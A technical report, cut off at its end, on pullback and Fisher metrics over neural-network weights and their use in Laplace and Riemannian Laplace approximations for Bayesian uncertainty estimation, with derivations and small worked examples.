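# Pullback metrics on neural-network weights and their use in Bayesian uncertainty estimation

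## Background: uncertainty over network weights, and how a metric measures distance

A pullback metric on a neural network's weights measures the distance between two settings of the weights by how much the network's outputs differ between them. Two weight vectors with very different numerical values can therefore be close together, because the network computes nearly the same thing with both. A small change to one sensitive weight can also correspond to a large distance. The metric comes from information geometry, which uses the mathematics of curved spaces to study families of probability distributions. Since 2023, several research groups have used it to improve estimates of how much to trust a network's predictions.

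In Bayesian uncertainty estimation, training yields a probability distribution over weights instead of a single best setting. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it, most often with a Gaussian, which forms an ellipsoidal cloud centred on the trained weights. They can use a metric to bend this cloud into a curved shape.

### From weights to predictions

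A network is a function $f(\theta, x)$ of an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image, and a vector $\theta$ of all $D$ adjustable numbers in the network, which this report calls its weights. The output is a list of $C$ numbers. After ordinary training, $\theta$ stays fixed and the network becomes a function of $x$ alone, whereas Bayesian methods let both $\theta$ and $x$ vary. Large language models have billions of weights, but a network with one input, ten hidden units and one output has $D = 31$, few enough for researchers to check an approximation against a nearly exact answer.

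The likelihood $p(y \mid f(\theta, x))$ turns the output into a probability for each possible target $y$. In regression it is usually a Gaussian centred on the output, with some noise variance $\sigma^2$; in classification it is a set of class probabilities computed from the outputs. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Most of the work in this field uses a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance $\alpha^{-1} I$, where $\alpha$ is the prior precision: a large $\alpha$ holds the weights close to zero. Bayes' theorem combines likelihood and prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights after $N$ training examples:

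$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\theta)\,\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid f(\theta, x_n))}{p(\text{data})}.$$

The denominator, known as the marginal likelihood, is an integral over all $D$ weights, and this integral is what puts the exact posterior out of reach. The numerator is easy to evaluate at any given $\theta$. Its negative logarithm,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid f(\theta, x_n)) - \log p(\theta),$$

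is the familiar training loss plus a penalty on large weights, since $-\log p(\theta)$ equals $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ up to a constant. The weights $\theta_*$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}$ have the highest posterior density, and their name is the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori). Ordinary training with weight decay therefore already aims at the MAP estimate. The Bayesian treatment departs from it at prediction time, when it averages over the posterior:

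$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) = \int p(y \mid f(\theta, x))\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta.$$

A model with two weights shows why the averaging is useful. Let $f(\theta, x) = \theta_1 x + \theta_2$, a straight line, and suppose the data consist of one observation at $x = 1$. Adding $t$ to $\theta_1$ and subtracting $t$ from $\theta_2$ leaves the output at $x = 1$ unchanged but shifts the output at $x = 3$ by $2t$. Many lines therefore fit the observation but spread apart away from it. With noise variance 0.01 and prior precision 1, the posterior standard deviation of the output is about 0.1 at $x = 1$ and about 1.4 at $x = 3$. Likewise, if a network's weight vectors that all fit the training data give conflicting outputs at a new input, the data do not determine the output there.

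One could also train a network to output its own variance. This works reasonably well near the training data, where the loss constrains the variance. Far from that data, the network extrapolates the variance as it does any other output, so the variance may be small where it should be large.

### The Laplace approximation

The ordinary Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that matches its peak and its curvature there. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) traces its use in neural networks to David MacKay's work of 1992. The derivation is short. Expand the loss to second order around the MAP estimate:

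$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_*) + \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)^\top(\theta - \theta_*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_*)^\top \nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)\,(\theta - \theta_*).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term drops out. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, which gives

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\theta_*, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left[\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)\right]^{-1}.$$

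The cloud is thin in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. The expansion also yields an estimate of the marginal likelihood, $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)}(2\pi)^{D/2}\det(\Sigma)^{1/2}$. Practitioners often choose the prior precision $\alpha$ after training, either by maximising this estimate or by cross-validation. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, say this tuning is crucial in practice but lacks theoretical justification. It matters when interpreting experiments, because a larger $\alpha$ shrinks the cloud around the MAP estimate and can hide a badly shaped approximation.

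For the straight line the loss is exactly quadratic, so the Laplace approximation is exact. It also becomes exact for a wide class of models as the amount of data grows without limit, as Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) note in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric*. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which requires an identifiable model, roughly one in which different weights always give different predictions. Neural networks do not meet that condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the approximation becomes exact for them.

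The Hessian $\nabla^2\mathcal{L}$, the matrix of second derivatives, poses two difficulties. First, a network with a million weights has a Hessian with $10^{12}$ entries, so most software keeps only the diagonal, a low-rank part, a block structure built from small factors, or the rows and columns for a chosen subset of weights. Second, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which a covariance matrix cannot have because they would mean negative variances. The Hessian has none at an exact minimum, but training usually stops near a minimum without reaching it, and there the Hessian often has some.

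The standard remedy is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Let $J_n$ be the Jacobian at input $x_n$, the $C \times D$ matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and let $H_n$ be the $C \times C$ Hessian of $-\log p(y_n \mid f)$ with respect to the outputs. The chain rule splits each example's contribution to the loss Hessian into two parts:

$$\nabla^2_\theta\left[-\log p(y_n \mid f(\theta, x_n))\right] = J_n^\top H_n J_n + \sum_{c=1}^{C} r_{n,c}\, \nabla^2_\theta f_c(\theta, x_n).$$

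The factor $r_{n,c}$ is the derivative of $-\log p(y_n \mid f)$ with respect to output $c$. For a Gaussian likelihood it is the prediction error divided by $\sigma^2$. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first part, which needs only first derivatives of the network, and discards the second. What remains cannot have negative eigenvalues for the usual likelihoods: for any vector $v$, the number $v^\top J_n^\top H_n J_n v$ is a weighted squared length of $J_n v$. With the prior included, the covariance becomes

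$$\Sigma = \left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top H_n J_n + \alpha I\right)^{-1},$$

and the term $\alpha I$ guarantees that the inverse exists.

Discarding the second part loses nothing if the prediction errors are all zero or if the network is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, reject the first justification, because a network with no errors on noisy data has overfitted, and build on the second. They interpret the Gauss–Newton matrix, which most people adopted for numerical convenience, as the exact curvature of a different model, the network's first-order expansion around $\theta_*$. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the Laplace approximation with this matrix equals the exact posterior of a Bayesian linear regression.

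That leaves a choice when it comes to prediction. The sampled predictive draws weight vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ from $q$, runs the network itself with each, and averages:

$$p(y \mid x, \text{data}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid f(\theta_s, x)), \qquad \theta_s \sim q.$$

The linearised predictive uses the same draws but replaces $f$ with the expansion

$$f_{\text{lin}}(\theta, x) = f(\theta_*, x) + J(x)(\theta - \theta_*).$$

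Immer and colleagues call these the "BNN predictive" and the "GLM predictive" (for Bayesian neural network and generalised linear model). Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, call them sampled and linearised Laplace. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* credits the linearised version to Foong and colleagues in 2019, while Bergamin and colleagues trace the idea to MacKay's 1992 work.

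Under the linearised predictive, the output at $x$ is Gaussian with mean $f(\theta_*, x)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, so regression requires no sampling. For the straight line, $J(x) = (x, 1)$, and this formula produces the standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.4 given earlier. The linearised and sampled predictives are the same there because the model is linear in its weights. In a network they can differ greatly, and researchers have repeatedly found that the sampled one underfits.

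### Metrics, geodesics and the exponential map

The contours of a Gaussian are ellipsoids, but the region of weight space where a network fits its data well generally curves. One could use a more flexible family of distributions, but Bergamin and colleagues proposed keeping the Gaussian and changing the geometry of the space around it. This requires some Riemannian geometry.

Consider a smooth curve through weight space that passes through the point $\theta$. Its velocity there is a tangent vector at $\theta$. In weight space this is an ordinary list of $D$ numbers, attached to a particular point. A metric tensor assigns to every point $\theta$ a symmetric positive-definite matrix $G(\theta)$, which varies smoothly from point to point and defines an inner product between tangent vectors:

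$$\langle u, v \rangle_\theta = u^\top G(\theta)\, v, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_\theta = \sqrt{v^\top G(\theta)\, v}.$$

Positive-definite means that $v^\top G(\theta) v > 0$ for every non-zero $v$, so every non-zero movement has a positive length. If $G(\theta) = I$ everywhere, lengths are Euclidean. A space with a positive-definite metric is a Riemannian manifold.

On the Earth's surface, for example, one degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometres at the equator and half that at 60 degrees north, so the same change in coordinates covers different distances at different latitudes. If latitude $\phi$ and longitude are measured in radians, the metric tensor in these coordinates is a diagonal matrix with entries $R^2$ and $R^2\cos^2\phi$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius.

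From lengths of velocities one gets lengths of curves. A curve $\gamma$ that starts at time 0 and ends at time 1 has length

$$\text{length}(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top\, G(\gamma(t))\, \dot\gamma(t)}\; dt,$$

where the dot marks a derivative with respect to time. The distance between two points is the length of the shortest curve that joins them. A geodesic is a curve that is shortest between any two of its points that lie close enough together. Over longer stretches it may lose that property: a great circle on the globe is a geodesic all the way round, but past the halfway point the other way is shorter. On a flat map the great-circle route from Helsinki to Vancouver bulges far to the north, although a pilot who flies it never turns left or right.

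To find geodesics one requires that small wiggles of the curve, with its endpoints held fixed, leave the length unchanged to first order. For curves travelled at constant speed the condition becomes a differential equation. Yu and colleagues give it in the standard form,

$$\ddot\gamma_k + \sum_{i,j=1}^{D} \Gamma^k_{ij}(\gamma)\, \dot\gamma_i\, \dot\gamma_j = 0, \qquad k = 1, \dots, D,$$

with coefficients known as Christoffel symbols:

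$$\Gamma^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{D} (G^{-1})_{kl}\left(\frac{\partial G_{jl}}{\partial \theta_i} + \frac{\partial G_{il}}{\partial \theta_j} - \frac{\partial G_{ij}}{\partial \theta_l}\right).$$

The Christoffel symbols describe how the coordinate directions change from one point to the next. The equation gives the coordinate acceleration of a path that never turns, as measured by the metric. The formula contains the inverse of $G$, so it is undefined if $G$ has a zero eigenvalue.

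A starting point and a starting velocity determine a geodesic. The exponential map at $\theta$ takes a tangent vector $v$, follows the geodesic that leaves $\theta$ with velocity $v$, and returns the point reached after one unit of time. Its inverse, the logarithmic map, takes a destination and returns the starting velocity that leads there. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) defines the exponential map only on a ball of tangent vectors around zero, because a geodesic may not continue for a full unit of time from every starting velocity. For most metrics the exponential map has no closed formula, so a computer has to integrate the geodesic's differential equation step by step.

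Geodesics have a closed form under the metric $G(\theta) = 1/\theta^2$ on a single weight $\theta > 0$. This metric measures relative change, so going from 1 to 2 is as far as going from 2 to 4. The only Christoffel symbol is $-1/\theta$, the geodesic equation is $\ddot\gamma = \dot\gamma^2/\gamma$, and its solution from $\theta_0$ with velocity $v$ is $\gamma(t) = \theta_0\, e^{t v/\theta_0}$. From $\theta_0 = 1$ with velocity $-2$, a Euclidean step lands at $-1$, outside the allowed range, while the exponential map gives $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. If $v$ is drawn from a Gaussian, the exponential map turns this symmetric distribution of velocities into a log-normal distribution of weights, which is skewed and strictly positive. This change of shape is due to the metric alone.

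No such change occurs if the metric $G(\theta)$ is the same matrix everywhere. All the derivatives in the Christoffel symbols are then zero, so the geodesic equation reduces to $\ddot\gamma = 0$. Its solution is $\gamma(t) = \theta + tv$, a straight line at constant velocity that reaches $\theta + v$ after one unit of time. This holds for any constant positive-definite matrix, so drawing velocities from $\mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ at the MAP estimate gives the ordinary Laplace approximation. To change the shape of this distribution, the metric must vary with the weights. A metric built from the network's outputs does so whenever the Jacobian changes with the weights in a way that affects lengths.

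### Rank and null space

Metrics of that kind depend on which weight changes affect the outputs. Stacking the Jacobians of all $N$ training inputs gives a matrix $J$ with $NC$ rows and $D$ columns. Its null space, also called the kernel, consists of the weight changes $v$ with $Jv = 0$, which leave every training output unchanged to first order. Its rank is the number of independent directions that remain, so the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to $D$. Since the rank cannot exceed the number of rows, a network with a million weights and 1,000 training examples of ten outputs each has a null space of at least 990,000 dimensions.

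With a Gaussian likelihood, the Gauss–Newton matrix is a multiple of $J^\top J$, and Roy and colleagues note that this matrix has the same null space as $J$. If $J^\top J v = 0$, then $v^\top J^\top J v = \lVert Jv \rVert^2 = 0$, so $Jv = 0$. Every weight change splits uniquely into a part in the null space and a part orthogonal to it.

In the straight-line example, $J = (1, 1)$ has rank 1, and its null space consists of all multiples of $(1, -1)$. Along that direction the posterior variance is 1, the same as the prior variance, because the observation gives no information about it. Along $(1, 1)$ the posterior variance is about 0.005.

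### Measures of quality

Most experiments in this literature report some of the same four measures. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log p(y \mid x, \text{data})$ over held-out examples, and lower is better. Confident errors increase it sharply. The loss on one example is 0.69 if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. For regression, papers often add the mean squared error of the average prediction, which does not depend on the stated uncertainty.

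Calibration error compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. In its usual form, the expected calibration error, one sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{m_b}{m}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|,$$

where $m_b$ of the $m$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Among predictions made with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should be correct. A low value does not make a classifier useful. One that ignores its input and always predicts the overall class frequencies can score close to zero, so calibration error means little without accuracy or negative log-likelihood beside it.

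AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In a typical test, a network trained on images of handwritten digits processes a mix of new digits and photographs of clothing, and each input gets an uncertainty score. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means unfamiliar inputs usually receive lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

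These three measures assess only predictions. Judging the approximate posterior itself requires the true posterior, which a long Markov-chain run can closely approximate for small models. Such a run is a random walk through weight space, with rules that make the visited points follow the exact posterior in the long run. Yu and colleagues used 20,000 samples from one such method, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), as their ground truth. They then computed the Wasserstein distance between these samples and those from each approximation, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For neural networks, they compared predictions instead of weights. Many different weight vectors give a network the same outputs, so two sets of samples can lie far apart in weight space and still describe the same functions.

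## How network outputs define a metric on the weights (from Rao and Amari onward)

### Telling distributions apart

In 1945 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed that the distance between two members of a family of probability distributions should reflect how easily they can be distinguished using data. The numerical difference between their parameters is a poor measure of this. For example, a shift in a Gaussian's mean from 0 to 0.1 is much easier to detect when the standard deviation is 1 than when it is 10.

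The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difficulty. It is the average of $\log p(y) - \log q(y)$ over data drawn from $p$, which is the average evidence per observation for $p$ against $q$. For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $\delta$ apart, it equals $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. Odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the correct mean correspond to a log-likelihood ratio of 3. With $\delta = 0.1$, reaching these odds takes about 600 observations if $\sigma = 1$ and about 60,000 if $\sigma = 10$.

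For a general family $p(y \mid \phi)$ with parameters $\phi$, expand the divergence for a small change $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\phi \,\Vert\, p_{\phi+\delta}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(\phi)\,\delta, \qquad F(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log p\;\nabla_\phi \log p^\top\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2_\phi \log p\right].$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, and the gradient $\nabla_\phi \log p(y \mid \phi)$ inside it is the score. The expansion has no constant term because a distribution has zero divergence from itself. It has no linear term because the score averages to zero:

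$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\phi \log p\right] = \int p\,\frac{\nabla_\phi p}{p}\,dy = \nabla_\phi \int p\,dy = \nabla_\phi 1 = 0.$$

The number of observations needed to detect a small change $\delta$ is therefore inversely proportional to $\delta^\top F \delta$, so halving the change quadruples the number needed.

Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value of the divergence, so it is not a distance. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, points out that this asymmetry disappears at second order, so $F$ gives a small change the same length in both directions. Rao took $F$ as a metric tensor, from which the usual formulas give the lengths of curves and the geodesics. Shun-ichi Amari developed the idea into the field of information geometry, and in 1998 applied it to training. Ordinary gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss falls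 fastest per unit of Euclidean movement. Descent with Amari's natural gradient, $F^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}$, follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of change in the predicted distribution.

Fisher information also behaves consistently if one relabels the parameters. A coin that lands heads with probability $\pi$ has Fisher information $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$ with respect to $\pi$. Classifiers usually work with the logit $z$, where $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $d\pi/dz = \pi(1-\pi)$. A small change $dz$ moves the probability by $\pi(1-\pi)\,dz$, and the squared length of that movement is

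$$\frac{\left[\pi(1-\pi)\,dz\right]^2}{\pi(1-\pi)} = \pi(1-\pi)\,dz^2.$$

Computing the Fisher information for $z$ directly gives the same factor, $\pi(1-\pi)$. This is a pullback in one dimension, because a change in $z$ has the same length as the change in $\pi$ that it causes.

### From outputs back to weights

The same step works for a whole network. Fix one input $x_n$ and let only the weights vary. The network becomes a map $h_n(\theta) = f(\theta, x_n)$ from the $D$-dimensional weight space to the $C$-dimensional space of outputs, and a velocity $v$ in weight space causes the velocity $J_n v$ in output space. Each output stands for a distribution over targets, so Rao's argument supplies a metric there. This output metric $M_n$ is the Fisher information of $p(y \mid f)$ with respect to $f$, evaluated at $f(\theta, x_n)$. Pulling it back gives the inner product

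$$\langle u, v \rangle_\theta = (J_n u)^\top M_n\,(J_n v) = u^\top \left(J_n^\top M_n J_n\right) v,$$

so the metric's matrix on weight space is $J_n^\top M_n J_n$. Pehle and Slotine (2026), in *Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems*, give the general definition for any smooth map between two spaces: send both tangent vectors through the derivative of the map, then take their inner product on the far side. The word "pullback" refers to direction. The map carries weights forward to outputs, and the construction brings the metric back.

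If the weights move along a curve $\gamma$, the outputs move along $h_n(\gamma)$ with velocity $J_n\dot\gamma$. The pullback metric is defined so that these two curves have equal length.

One input says little about a network, so Yu and colleagues sum the contributions of all $N$ training inputs:

$$G(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top M_n J_n.$$

The sum is itself a single pullback. Stack the maps into one, $h(\theta) = (h_1(\theta), \dots, h_N(\theta))$, which sends a weight vector to all $NC$ outputs at once. Its Jacobian is the stacked matrix $J$. On the space of all outputs, use the product metric, whose matrix $M$ has the blocks $M_1, \dots, M_N$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying block by block gives

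$$J^\top M J = \begin{pmatrix} J_1^\top & \cdots & J_N^\top \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} M_1 & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & M_N \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} J_1 \\ \vdots \\ J_N \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top M_n J_n.$$

Under the product metric, squared lengths add, as in Pythagoras' theorem. This rule is appropriate here because the targets are independent given the inputs and weights, so their log-likelihoods, KL divergences and Fisher informations also add.

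Yu and colleagues note that $G$ may not meet the textbook definition of a pullback metric, which requires positive definiteness, because the maps $h_n$ may not be one-to-one. $G$ is positive definite exactly when the stacked Jacobian has rank $D$. A single input cannot give rank $D$ when $C < D$, but many inputs together can. If the rank is lower than $D$, some non-zero weight changes have zero length and the metric is degenerate. Yu and colleagues avoid this by adding the prior precision, and they call the resulting regularised pullback metric, $G(\theta) + \alpha I$, the Fisher metric.

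### The same matrix from the Fisher information

One can also reach $G$ without geometry, by treating the weights as the parameters of a distribution over all $N$ targets and computing their Fisher information directly. The chain rule gives the score as $\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid f(\theta, x_n)) = J_n^\top \nabla_f \log p$. The Jacobian does not depend on $y$, so it comes outside the average:

$$F(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[J_n^\top\, \nabla_f \log p\; \nabla_f \log p^\top J_n\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top\, \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_f \log p\; \nabla_f \log p^\top\right] J_n = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top M_n J_n.$$

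Martens takes this route and credits the result to Park and colleagues in 2000. Yu and colleagues start instead from the second derivatives, which shows the link to the loss Hessian. Each input's contribution to that Hessian is the Gauss–Newton part plus a remainder, in which the factors $r_{n,c}$ multiply the network's own second derivatives. Up to sign, these factors are the score with respect to the outputs, so their average over $y$ is zero. Because the network's second derivatives do not depend on $y$, the remainder also averages to zero, however large those derivatives are, and $J_n^\top M_n J_n$ is left.

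This works only if $y$ comes from the model's own distribution $p(y \mid f(\theta, x_n))$ at the current weights. With the observed target $y_n$ instead, the score is generally not zero and the remainder stays. The training targets therefore influence $G$ only through the weights at which it is evaluated, so the sum could also include unlabelled inputs.

Amari's original definition also averaged over the distribution of inputs, which is usually unknown. Even when it is known, the average is rarely computable. Martens mentions one case that Amari solved, a network with no hidden units, a single sigmoid-shaped output and Gaussian inputs, and adds that nobody has shown how to do it in high dimensions for networks with even one hidden layer. Using the inputs at hand removes the obstacle, but it has left the terminology in a mess. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical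 Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, report that authors close to statistics call the version with given inputs the "empirical Fisher", while machine-learning authors call it simply the Fisher. In machine learning "empirical Fisher" usually means a matrix that uses the observed targets too:

$$\tilde F(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log p(y_n \mid f(\theta, x_n))\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y_n \mid f(\theta, x_n))^\top.$$

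The empirical Fisher matrix $\tilde F$ has the same form as a one-sample estimate of $F$, but it takes $y_n$ from the data instead of sampling it from the model. Martens gives an example with a single weight, where $f = \theta$, the noise has unit variance and the only observation is $y = 0$. The Fisher information is 1 everywhere, while $\tilde F = \theta^2$. As a metric, $\tilde F$ would shrink all lengths towards zero near $\theta = 0$, where the model fits best.

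### The output metric for common likelihoods

Choosing a likelihood fixes the output metric. Four cases cover nearly all the experiments in this field:

| Likelihood | Network output | Output metric $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed variance $\sigma^2$ | mean $f$ | $I/\sigma^2$ |
| Bernoulli (two classes) | logit $f$, with $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ | $\pi(1-\pi)$ |
| Softmax ($C$ classes) | logits $f$, with $\pi_c = e^{f_c}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$ | $\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$ |
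| Gaussian, learned variance | mean $\mu$ and log-variance $\gamma$ | $\mathrm{diag}(e^{-\gamma}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ |

The Gaussian with fixed variance gives a flat output space, where distance is Euclidean distance in units of the noise. The softmax entry comes from differentiating $-\log p(y = c \mid f) = -f_c + \log\sum_j e^{f_j}$ twice. The term $-f_c$ is linear and drops out, the first derivatives of the remaining term are the probabilities $\pi$, and the second derivatives are $\mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$. For probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ this matrix is

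$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & -0.14 & -0.07 \\ -0.14 & 0.16 & -0.02 \\ -0.07 & -0.02 & 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row sums to zero, so shifting all three logits by the same amount has zero length. This is correct, because the shift doesn't change the probabilities. The softmax output metric is therefore degenerate even before we pull it back to a network's weights.

For classifiers, $M$ also shrinks as predictions become confident. For a Bernoulli output, it is 0.25 at $\pi = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $\pi = 0.99$. The path from 0 to 5 on a single logit therefore has length 1.41, while the path from 5 to 10 has length 0.15. A well-trained classifier is confident about most of its training inputs, so the few near a decision boundary can dominate the sum.

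The pullback metric can vary with the weights even when the Jacobian does not. In logistic regression, the logit is $\theta^\top x_n$ and its Jacobian is $x_n^\top$. Yu and colleagues obtain $G(\theta) = X^\top \Lambda X$ before adding the prior, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries $\pi_n(1-\pi_n)$ change with $\theta$. In linear regression with fixed noise, the Jacobian and the output-space metric are both constant, so the pullback metric is constant and its geodesics are straight lines.

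### When the metric equals the Gauss–Newton matrix

The Gauss–Newton matrix $\sum_n J_n^\top H_n J_n$ has the same form as $G$. Its inner factor $H_n$ is the Hessian of $-\log p(y_n \mid f)$ at the observed target, whereas $M_n$ is the average of that Hessian over targets drawn from the model. If the Hessian does not depend on the target, then $H_n = M_n$ and the Gauss–Newton matrix equals $G$ at every $\theta$.

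This is the case for every exponential family whose natural parameters are the network's outputs. Such a likelihood has the form

$$\log p(y \mid f) = f^\top T(y) - \log Z(f) + \text{a term without } f,$$

where $T(y)$ is some function of the target and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The target multiplies $f$ linearly, so it disappears after two derivatives and leaves $M_n = H_n = \nabla^2_f \log Z$. The fixed-variance Gaussian, Bernoulli and softmax rows of the table all qualify. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the equivalence as a textbook proposition. Kunstner and colleagues trace its history in machine learning from Heskes in 2000, for squared error, through Pascanu and Bengio in 2014, for cross-entropy, to Martens's general result of the same year. Statisticians had known it earlier under the name of Fisher scoring.

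Under this condition, the covariance of a Gauss–Newton Laplace approximation is the inverse of the regularised pullback metric at the MAP estimate. The ordinary Laplace approximation therefore uses the metric, but only at that point.

A network that predicts its own variance breaks the condition. Martens works through the case of a mean $\mu$ and a log-variance $\gamma$, where

$$H = e^{-\gamma}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & y-\mu \\ y-\mu & \tfrac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

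At $\mu = \gamma = 0$ and $y = 2$, $H$ is $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. Its determinant is $-2$, so one eigenvalue is negative and $H$ cannot serve as a metric. Averaging over targets drawn from the model replaces $y - \mu$ with 0 and $(y-\mu)^2$ with $e^\gamma$, which gives the positive-definite matrix in the table. Martens's other remedy gives the same matrix by converting $\mu$ and $\gamma$ into natural parameters inside the network and then computing the Gauss–Newton matrix as usual.

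The Gauss–Newton matrix also depends on how one splits the computation between network and loss. Kunstner and colleagues give an extreme example with squared error, where counting the whole network as part of the loss makes the "Gauss–Newton matrix" the full Hessian. A less extreme example is the choice of where to put the sigmoid in a two-class network. For a logit with $\pi = 0.9$, if the sigmoid belongs to the loss, the Gauss–Newton curvature with respect to the logit is $\pi(1-\pi) = 0.09$ for either target. If the sigmoid belongs to the network, the output is $\pi$, and the curvature with respect to the logit is 0.01 for target 1 and 0.81 for target 0. The Fisher information is the same for either split, since averaging the last two values under the model gives $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$. The values 0.01 and 0.81 are also those of the empirical Fisher, which Kunstner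 and colleagues identify as a Gauss–Newton matrix with an unhelpful split between network and loss.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is $f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(a, 0)$. Take the inputs 1 and 2, Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a positive $w_2$. On these inputs $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, so the Jacobian at $x$ is $(w_2 x,\; w_1 x)$. At the weights $(1, 2)$ the network computes $2x$ for positive $x$, and

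$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G(1,2) = J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \\ 10 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 25, along $(2, 1)$, and 0, along $(1, -2)$. Increasing $w_1$ by 0.1 changes the outputs from 2 and 4 to 2.2 and 4.4, a Euclidean distance of 0.447. The step has the same length under the metric, $\sqrt{20 \times 0.1^2} = 0.447$. A step of 0.1 times $(1, -2)$, to the weights $(1.1, 1.8)$, has zero length under the metric, but it lowers the slope from 2 to 1.98 and the outputs by 0.02 and 0.04. The metric is built from first derivatives, so it does not capture this second-order change, which occurs because the straight step drifts slightly off the curve on which the slope is exactly 2.

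The weights $(2, 1)$ lie on that curve too and give the same function for every input. The metric there is

$$G(2,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An increase of 0.1 in $w_1$ now has length 0.224, half of what it had before, as it should be, because $w_1$ now multiplies a hidden value half as large. The rescaling $(w_1, w_2) \mapsto (2w_1, w_2/2)$ sends $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1)$ and never changes the function. It turns a step $v$ into $Av$ with $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac{1}{2})$, and multiplying out confirms that $A^\top G(2,1)\,A = G(1,2)$. Corresponding steps therefore have equal lengths under this metric, which Euclidean length does not generally give. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, describe the same symmetry for every hidden unit of a wider network, provided the activation is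 positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by $c > 0$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$.

The example also corrects a remark by Martens, who argues that for ReLU networks the loss Hessian coincides with the Gauss–Newton matrix wherever it exists, because each ReLU is made of straight pieces. That overlooks the products between weights of different layers. Here $\partial^2 f/\partial w_1 \partial w_2 = x$, which is not zero. With targets 1 and 3, the network at $(1, 2)$ overshoots by 1 at both inputs, and the Hessian of the squared-error loss is

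$$\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \\ 10 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + (1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2)\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 13 \\ 13 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 27.5 and $-2.5$. Piecewise-linear activations do not spare one the choice between the Hessian and the metric.

### Computing without the full matrix

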